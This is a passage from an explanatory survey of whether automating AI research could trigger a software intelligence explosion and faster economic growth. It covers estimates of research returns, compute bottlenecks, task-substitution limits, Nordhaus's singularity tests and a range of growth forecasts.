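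Evidence of acceleration became stronger in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its main finding was that progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI systems doing research, and Mowshowitz calculates that this is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

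Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public evidence allows more than one reading. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Even one doubling of the growth rate would not establish hyperbolic growth, and the 2024 acceleration apparently had a different cause, the new training methods.

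### Benchmarks and real work

Benchmark trends may be a poor guide to how fast AI systems improve at the work people actually give them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. Converting scores on Epoch AI's index into time horizons gives 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026, at an 80% success rate. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated trend.

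The size of the gap is uncertain. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation beyond the range that METR's older tasks could measure, and a failure in real work may mean that the request was unclear or impossible. Requiring 80% success also gives a much shorter horizon than requiring 50%. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a hundredfold difference, and METR's finding that models do worse on messier tasks also suggests that the gap is real. A few months of company data are too little to establish how fast the horizon for real work is growing, and that growth could still be exponential with a longer doubling time.

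## Estimates of the return on AI research

If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would speed up if the returns ratio, r, were above one and slow down if it were below one. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research on it has grown. Their best estimates run from about 0.8 to 4, and most of the error ranges include one. All the estimates for modern AI come from years in which computing power was growing quickly, so they may not hold when it is fixed.

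### Dividing progress by effort

When technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the first growth rate divided by the second. The usual measure of AI technology is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computation a system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts its growth at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, which is 2.5-fold. Staff at the leading AI companies have grown at 0.86 a year, or 2.4-fold, since late 2022. Therefore

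r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold increase needed to keep progress from slowing. The ratio for computer chips was about 5.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four measurements that disagree widely.

| What the measurement covers | Growth per year | Weight | r from this measurement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
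| Computation to run a language model at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computation to train a language model to a fixed level | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computation to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model training gains that don't depend on the size of the training run | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

Tadepalli gives the first measurement the most weight because the cost of running a model determines how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. But that measurement comes from the prices of a small set of models between April 2024 and November 2025. With equal weights, the average falls to 0.79 and r to 0.92, so the choice of weights alone can move r across the threshold.

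The measure of research effort matters even more. Research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by only about 23% a year, which would put r at about 4. If research effort also includes the computing power used for experiments, it has grown at about 1.15 a year, and r is 0.8. Tadepalli also assumes that AI tools contributed little to research during these years. If they contributed a growing share, research effort grew faster than the headcount and the true r is lower.

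### Published estimates

In an early estimate based on computer chess, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) found an r of 0.83, which would mean slowing progress. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), consider chess less relevant to modern AI than image recognition, for which Epoch AI had estimated 1.4. They also cite central estimates of 1.6 for game-playing systems that learn by trial and error, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

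These figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson argue that counting improvements made after a model's initial training could up to double r, and that counting new abilities might double it again. Their best guess for r is 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if hardware stays fixed.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden make similar adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

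| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Start from Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Double it, because efficient training also yields more capable systems | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after initial training | 4 |
| Remove the growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Remove algorithms that became useful only on larger hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for returns falling by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

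The 1.4 comes from historical data, but much of the rest of the estimate is based on judgement. The doubling in the second row, for example, relies on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the final figure would be 0.6. Davidson and Houlden account for the uncertainty with a range from a third of their estimate to three times it.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research effort by the number of published papers. They found an r of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. But a count of papers in one field misses ideas from others. For instance, language models use residual connections, which owe much to work on vision.

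Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending:

research effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 a year.

Efficiency grew at about 1.1 a year, so r is 0.96, half the figure from counting papers.

| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
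|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, adjusted | – | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, from papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision, from papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

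The ranges are not strictly comparable because some are statistical intervals and others are guesses. The estimates also share much of their data, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent studies would be.

Most estimates of the return on AI research measure the efficiency of training, although the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the efficiency of running a trained model. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether research has similar returns on both.

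### Why one ratio may not be enough

The simple model treats better AI as more researchers, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. Progress then depends on efficiency, meaning how much work a chip does on the tasks AI can do, and on capability, meaning the share of tasks AI can do.

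The tasks that humans must still do limit how much efficiency alone can raise research output. The size of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Tadepalli uses 0.61, and at any value below one the slowest tasks constrain total output. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold, compared with about 370-fold if it can do 90%. Growth can keep accelerating only if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking.

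Greater AI capability alone can't keep increasing the amount of research. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. However many tasks AI learns to do, total research can't exceed the work of 2,000 people, because the company is spreading the same chips over more tasks. Only greater efficiency adds to the AI workforce, much as population growth adds to the human one.

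An explosion therefore requires two ratios to exceed one. The first is r, already calculated as 1.07. The second compares how fast the human share of tasks shrinks with how fast research effort grows.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the shrinking human share from METR's time horizons. The calculation assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. In METR's task suite, each doubling of the horizon then removes about 60% of the remaining human work. Horizons have grown at 1.93 a year since 2023, and better software accounts for 46% of that growth. The human share therefore shrinks at

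1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 ≈ 1.16 a year,

where 1.31 describes how quickly tasks thin out as they get longer. Because some substitution between tasks is possible, the share needs to shrink at only 0.39 times the growth rate of research effort. The second ratio is thus

1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5.

Capability appears to be growing comfortably fast enough, but the figure of 1.31 is based on only 15 timed tasks longer than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour gives 0.52, so that each doubling of the horizon removes only 30% of the remaining human work and the ratio drops to about 1.4. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, so a longer horizon may automate less of that research than assumed here.

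### How often both conditions hold

Tadepalli used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs, to test how much these uncertainties matter. The simulation used 200,000 draws from ranges for six inputs. For each input, the last column shows how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if someone knew that input exactly.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Uncertainty removed |
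|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth per year | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
| Research staff growth per year | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Time horizon growth per year | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |
| Software's share of horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| How quickly tasks thin out with length | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only capability was fast enough in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The figure depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need. The model also never allows AI to take over the last human tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research.

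The more robust result is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since it had the lower ratio in 80% of draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth met both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Efficiency growth matters so much because its baseline ratio is close to one and its range is wide.

That range may still be too narrow, because it gives almost no weight to values near 0.09, the lowest of the four measurements used to set the baseline. If that measurement is the right one for a world with fixed computing power, efficiency falls short of the test's threshold by a factor of ten.

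Even if the estimate of 1.07 were exactly right, efficiency would have to double about 50 times before growth was ten times as fast. This calculation assumes a duplication parameter of 1 and no human bottleneck.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

AI researchers need computing power to run experiments that test their ideas, and a software explosion would multiply the researchers without adding chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages during this period. If labour and computing power are easy to swap, companies should have responded by using far more computing power per employee.

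Each 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power was associated with a 2.6% rise in computing power per employee. This is an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power of 2.58, high enough for abundant AI labour to make up for scarce chips.

But training runs also became much larger. If an experiment is useful only when it is nearly as large as the latest training run, the relevant measure is the number of experiments of that size a company can afford. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra labour would then be useless without extra experiments. An explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, and in that case human researchers could eventually cause one without AI.

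The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the second estimate is especially weak, as they acknowledge.

Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case in which extra labour always helps, but less than extra labour and computing power together. For this case they multiply r by labour's share of research spending, about a third, which lowers the estimate from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for vision. Under this assumption, an explosion on fixed hardware looks unlikely.

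Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of performance. Both inputs double, so there is no reason to cut r to a third. However, this reply fails if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. More efficient algorithms improve the experiments and the main training run equally, so a company can still run only the same number of full-sized experiments.

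The return on AI research depends heavily on whether small experiments reliably predict how large models will perform. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. This suggests that small experiments can be informative, but predicting how a known design will perform is easier than discovering which new design will work at full size.

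A bottleneck could prevent an explosion but still allow a large jump in speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that, with an elasticity of about 0.83, unlimited AI labour would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden consider replacing each human researcher with 30 AI researchers who think 30 times as fast. This would increase labour 900-fold, but their median estimate is that software progress would become only eight times as fast. In their model, such an initial jump makes it fairly likely that several years of progress would occur in one year, even though r soon falls below one.

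### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Some algorithms barely help a small training run but save a great deal of computation in a large one. Tadepalli reports that Gundlach and colleagues (2025) measured this by retraining older language-model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depended on scale contributed a factor of about 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6.

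Part of the measured progress in algorithms may be the effect of more chips. This could make most estimates of r, the return on AI research, unreliable for predicting a software explosion, because companies wouldn't be able to keep enlarging their training runs during one.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but expects the effect to be small, because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, when training runs haven't grown much, rather than over a decade. In an example with invented numbers, a company's 2026 model uses three times as much computation as its 2025 model, and the old algorithms would have needed about 3.3 times the 2026 model's computation to match it. If the company tests both sets of algorithms at the 2025 scale, the gain is 2.5-fold.

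Using 2.5 instead of 3.3 lowers the continuous growth rate of efficiency, and so r, by about a quarter. The same correction would lower Tadepalli's estimate from 1.07 to 0.81. Davidson's reply is about companies' internal figures, so it does less to defend published estimates that use training data from a decade in which the size of training runs changed enormously.

### Spending that rises faster than results

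Critics also point to the growing cost of progress. El Louadi reports that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while yearly gains on the MMLU test shrank. Gains on any test would shrink as results approached the maximum score.

The rise in spending is compatible with an r above one, since chip research also became far more expensive while its r was about 5. El Louadi's spending figures grew at a continuous rate of about 0.31 a year, and dividing Tadepalli's 0.92 for efficiency by that rate would give an r of about 3. Total spending is too crude a measure of research effort for this to be a serious estimate, but it shows that we can't tell whether r is below one from rising costs without a comparable measure of progress.

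Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology, and stresses that forecasters have often underestimated it.

Naam draws on a model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who calculate a smaller gap between actual and required feedback. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure has been rising. The feedback would have to be about 1.7 times as strong as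 this estimate, which is well below Naam's range.

Both calculations suggest that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. This is consistent with an r above one, which describes research that AI has fully automated. Today's feedback is weaker partly because people still do much of the work. The near-term outlook depends mainly on how quickly the 9% is rising, which a single average can't show.

### What AI companies report about their own research

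Chan and colleagues collected several measures of research automation that AI companies published in 2026. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March, and 26% in August. OpenAI reported using AI in practically every part of the company, and Google reported using it in almost all work that involves writing code.

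These figures are shares of work and can easily be mistaken for gains in speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, each person's output would rise by 35%. The gain could be smaller if staff have to check the results, or larger if AI also helps with the other 74%. The share of code is even harder to interpret, because programming is only one part of research and AI may be writing code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

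METR found that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI's contribution to research. This finding comes closer to measuring speed, and it is strong evidence that the feedback exists, but it doesn't show whether r is above one.

OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging problems that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. If such tasks are hard to automate, they could limit the gains from automating everything else.

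### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most useful missing figure is how fast efficiency is growing in the newest models at a fixed amount of computation. Davidson proposes that companies train their latest algorithms at the previous year's scale and publish the comparison. This would remove most of the bias from algorithms whose benefits depend on scale. Companies would also need to report how much computation it takes to run models at a fixed level of performance, since that determines how many AI researchers their chips can run. Falling prices are a poor substitute because they also reflect cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins.

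Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to disclose how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. With these figures, economists could stop using headcounts or published papers as stand-ins for research effort, the denominator in estimates of the return on research.

Even with better records, it would be hard to separate the effects of computing power, staff and algorithms, because all three have grown together. Ho and Whitfill therefore suggest experiments that randomly assign researchers different computing budgets. If those with small budgets find nearly as many useful improvements, labour can replace much of the computing power and the higher estimates of r become more credible. Researchers would then have to test the improvements on the largest models, which only a few companies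 can afford to do.

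## From faster technology to faster economic growth

Even if AI research sped up dramatically, economic growth might not. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports Charles Jones's point that an ordinary desktop has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. That is about 27 doublings, or 53 years of Moore's Law, yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

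### A sector's share times its growth

Economists estimate a sector's contribution to growth by multiplying its share of output by its productivity growth. A sector that makes up 3% of output and improves by 20% a year contributes

3% × 20% = 0.6 percentage points

to the growth of the whole economy. A sector that makes up 60% of output would contribute as much by improving 1% a year. The economist Arnold Kling applies the same rule to computers.

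Computing has improved faster than almost anything else. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, compares modern machines with the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, clerks who could add several columns of figures at once. He states that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year from 1940 to 2014. A fall that fast would make computing about 10^24 times cheaper, far more than the "millions of billions" he gives for the whole period since the nineteenth century. The 53% is probably the annual growth in computations per dollar, which gives a gain of about 50 trillion-fold.

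A slow improvement across a large part of the economy can matter more than a fast one in a small part. In 1997 Jeremy Greenwood, Zvi Hercowitz and Per Krusell studied American business equipment of all kinds, whose price had fallen by about 3% a year relative to consumer goods since the Second World War. Income from equipment was roughly a sixth of national income, so the falling price directly added about half a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour. Firms also bought more equipment as it became cheaper, which raised the contribution to about 0.7 points, or nearly 60% of that growth.

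In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) question whether falling equipment prices measure the right thing. In their view, a better computer raises productivity only in the tasks that computers already do.

Computers had their clearest effect on American growth in the late 1990s, when growth in output per hour rose by about one percentage point. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve attributed about two-thirds of the increase to information technology, including both the production of computers and their use in other industries. Dale Jorgenson attributed the timing to the chip industry, which around 1995 began introducing a new generation every two years instead of every three, making prices fall faster. So faster progress in one technology can speed up a whole economy, but the extra growth from information technology was less than one percentage point,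 and it faded in the mid-2000s.

### Price falls that official indexes may have missed

Some of the later slowdown in computing may be measurement error. The official US index of processor prices compares each chip's price with its own earlier price. This works if old chips get cheaper when better ones arrive, but in the 2000s Intel largely stopped cutting the prices of its older models. Suppose a $300 chip is replaced by one with 50% more performance at the same price. The index records no change, although the price per unit of performance has fallen by a third.

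David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimated the price of chip performance directly and found that it fell by roughly 40% a year around 2010, while the official index fell by less than 10%. The result depends on the measure of quality. The economist Kenneth Flamm gives a reason to include chip features that affect production cost, apart from their effect on benchmark scores. Clock speeds had also stalled by then, so part of the slowdown was real.

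An error of this size in chip prices would have only a small effect on national growth. If prices in a sector worth 0.5% of output fell 30 percentage points a year faster than official figures show, true growth would be about 0.15 points higher. Nordhaus adds that mismeasuring goods sold to other firms doesn't hide growth altogether. If chips improve more than the statistics show, the firms that use them will appear to become more productive for no apparent reason. He looked for such unexplained gains outside information technology and found no broad pattern up to 2014.

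### Whether cheaper computing gains or loses share

The accounting rule describes a single moment, but over decades a sector's share of the economy can change greatly, depending on how much more people buy when the price falls. Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, considers two futures in which computing becomes a thousand times cheaper. If computers keep doing mostly the same things, they become almost free and stop contributing to growth. If they take over more and more economic activities, those activities start to improve at the pace of Moore's Law. His example is communications, where he puts productivity growth at 4% or 5% a year for decades, then at 70% a year from around 1990, once digital technology took over.

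The difference depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. If it is above one, purchases rise faster than the price falls, so spending goes up. The table assumes that computing starts at 2% of spending and becomes 1,000 times cheaper relative to everything else, which takes 20 years at the pace of Moore's Law. It also assumes a constant elasticity of substitution between computing and other goods, which nearly equals the elasticity of demand while computing's share of spending is small.

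| Elasticity | Computing's share after 20 years | Contribution to growth if computing still improves 35% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 0.02 points |
| 0.9 | 1.0% | 0.4 points |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.7 points |
| 1.1 | 3.9% | 1.4 points |
| 1.5 | 39% | 14 points |

Quiggin calls an elasticity of one a knife-edge, because only that value keeps computing's share and its contribution constant. As with the difficulty parameter, though, both can look steady for decades if the value is close to one. He suggests that the elasticity might stay near one because, in problems such as weather forecasting, steady improvements in the result require exponential increases in computation.

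A reader of Quiggin's post replied that the elasticity reflects how many activities computers can take over. This seems right, and it means past elasticities are a poor guide if AI can suddenly do new kinds of work. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) reposted his argument in October in response to the debate about AI and growth. In a second repost, in November, he asked whether demand for AI would grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. He thought it slightly more plausible that AI would transform fields such as coding and mathematics but leave others largely unaffected, in which case most of the investment in data centres would be lost.

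Nordhaus tested the demand side with American data on 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Six categories linked to information technology gained share as a group, but he found no consistent sign that demand for them was elastic. Even very elastic demand couldn't make growth infinite, because the economy could grow at most as fast as its fastest-growing sector.

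### When slow tasks hold back the rest

In the 1960s William Baumol observed that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy while slower ones expand. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) apply this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and argue that whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth.

The strength of the limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose the economy consists of two equally important tasks, with output levels x and y, and the elasticity is 0.5. Total output is then

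1 / (0.5/x + 0.5/y).

If both tasks start at 1 and only x improves, the results are as follows.

| Output of the fast task (x) | Output of the slow task (y) | Total output | Fast task's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 1% |
| infinite | 1 | 2 | 0% |

Making half of the economy infinitely productive only doubles output. The first doubling of that half's productivity raises output by a third, but going from 100 times its original productivity to infinity adds just 1%, because by then people spend almost nothing on that half.

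Jones and Tonetti give a general formula. If AI makes tasks that account for a share s of output infinitely productive, and the elasticity is σ, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

| Tasks made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of output | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, a third of output | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of output | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
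| 95% of output | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Infinitely good software would raise output by 2% or less at the two lower elasticities, but at an elasticity of one, automating even a single task would make output infinite.

The formula also assumes that people whose tasks are automated don't move to the remaining tasks. If they could all move and do those tasks equally well, every figure in the table would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). Automating half of the economy would then quadruple output instead of doubling it, and automating cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3 would raise it by almost 80%. Retraining a software engineer as a nurse or an electrician takes time, so the actual gains probably lie between these two cases, and they are finite in both.

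Slow tasks also help explain why two centuries of automation haven't made growth accelerate continuously. In a simple model by Joseph Zeira, with an elasticity of one, growth in income per person equals g / (1 − α), where g is the growth of technology and α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. If g is 1% and automation raises α from a third to a half, growth rises from 1.5% to 2%. But US growth and capital's share were both fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues show that with an elasticity below one, automating more tasks raises capital's share, while improving the machines that already do a task lowers capital's share by making that task cheaper. These effects can cancel out, so growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly everything.

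### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Growth can become infinite in Nordhaus's model if information capital, meaning computers and software, can easily replace labour. Information capital then takes up a growing share of production, and because the economy can produce more of it, growth leads to further growth. In his example, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for about 70 years and then rises sharply.

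Nordhaus looked for early signs of this in US data. For tests with a positive result, he extended the trend to estimate when economic growth might exceed 20% a year.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | Time until growth exceeds 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous, since estimates are close to one | – |
| Productivity growth is rising | No, it peaked in the 1950s | – |
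| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | About a century |
| Capital is growing ever faster than output | No | – |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes | More than a century |
| Hidden productivity gains appear outside information technology | No | – |

He concluded that the singularity was not near and published the study in a journal in 2021. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises the published tests, which also cover the growth of wages and the cost of capital, and reports the same conclusion.

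Newer data still don't suggest that explosive growth is near. Jones and Tonetti estimate that capital's share of income in private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach 80%, the level Nordhaus treats as a sign that growth has become explosive, around 2120. Jones and Tonetti also cite a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5, which would change the result of the first test from ambiguous to negative.

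The AI boom has so far affected spending more than productivity. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported. Including the stock market boom raises the estimate to 0.6%. Furman believes that AI has begun to raise productivity too, but calls the signs debatable and not large.

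The tests are better at describing the present than at giving early warning. Nordhaus extends slow trends in a straight line, although in his own model they would steepen as growth accelerated. A commenter on the forum post objects that the tests use a small amount of fairly recent data and rely heavily on one view of how technology changes. Most of the data come from a period when computers helped people with their work but couldn't do all of it. This matters because, in Nordhaus's example, reducing an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes output per pilot infinite.

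### Forecasts of modest growth

Some forecasts of AI's effect on productivity multiply the share of work that AI will change by the savings it will bring. If AI changes 5% of the economy's work over a decade and cuts the cost of that work by 15%, productivity rises by 0.75% in total, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. If it changes 30% and cuts the cost by 25%, the gain is ten times as large. According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Daron Acemoglu used this formula in 2024, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used it the same year with different inputs. Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel expected it to add 0.7.

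Jones and Tonetti model the feedback that this calculation leaves out. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which leads to more ideas and then to even better machines. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth. Most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks, because machines improve faster than people do.

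The historical estimate depends heavily on how fast firms automated tasks. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate how many tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call heroic. In their main estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

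The forecasts depend heavily on how fast machines improve. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

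Both versions assume diminishing returns to research, with a difficulty parameter, beta, of 3 for ideas in general. But each 1% increase in ideas makes machines about 4% more productive in the first version and 10% in the second, so beta measured in machine productivity is about 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Growth can therefore explode even if research gets steadily harder, as long as machines can eventually do everything.

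In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth of 4% to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They recommend first asking how much richer people will be and then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, while growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. They have bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

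Moll and Imas expect AI's abilities to keep growing explosively, but they have doubts about the conditions needed to turn those abilities into double-digit growth. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on automated goods instead of on land, personal care or other things that AI can't make cheap. Firms would need customers and a reason to invest, and the gains would have to withstand AI-driven cyberattacks. They also think AI would have to automate research and development.

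### Forecasts of explosive growth

Many people who build AI expect much faster economic growth. Moll and Imas quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said AI could raise growth to 10% to 15% a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that growth could reach 30% or more in the coming decade. They also quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to prepare for an economy that doubles during the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as doubling every year, though the words they quote don't specify how long a doubling would take. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that two influential reports define explosive growth as 30% a year, a rate that would double the world economy every two to three years.

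Standard growth theory allows this. If machines can do all the work, the diminishing returns to capital in Solow's model disappear and output is proportional to capital:

output = B × capital,

where B is the yearly output per unit of capital. If the economy invests 20% of its output and 5% of its capital wears out each year, then

growth = 20% × B − 5%.

With B at 0.4, roughly its current value in Jones and Tonetti's model, growth is 3%. If better technology doubles B, growth rises to 11%, and a second doubling raises it to 27%. Growth keeps accelerating as long as technology keeps raising B, even if nobody does more research.

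Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) criticises Jones and Tonetti. The blog's author expects earlier automation, and therefore growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper.

Growth could also reach double digits for a few years without any explosion. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research institute, works out three scenarios up to 2030 without estimating how likely each is. AI raises output in 2030 by 1.6% in the modest scenario, 8.3% in the middle one and 32% in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy is growing by 15% a year.

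This happens even though the study assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and that people do the physical work. AI's contribution to research adds very little by 2030. A short period of double-digit growth therefore doesn't require all of Moll and Imas's conditions, because it hardly depends on automated research.

| Forecast or scenario | Annual economic growth |
|---|---|
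| Jones and Tonetti, past pattern continues | 2.5% by 2075 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5% over the next 10–15 years |
| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy like the computer industry | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Amodei | 10–15% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | 15% by 2030 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% or more within a decade |
| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 |

### The assumption that divides the two sides

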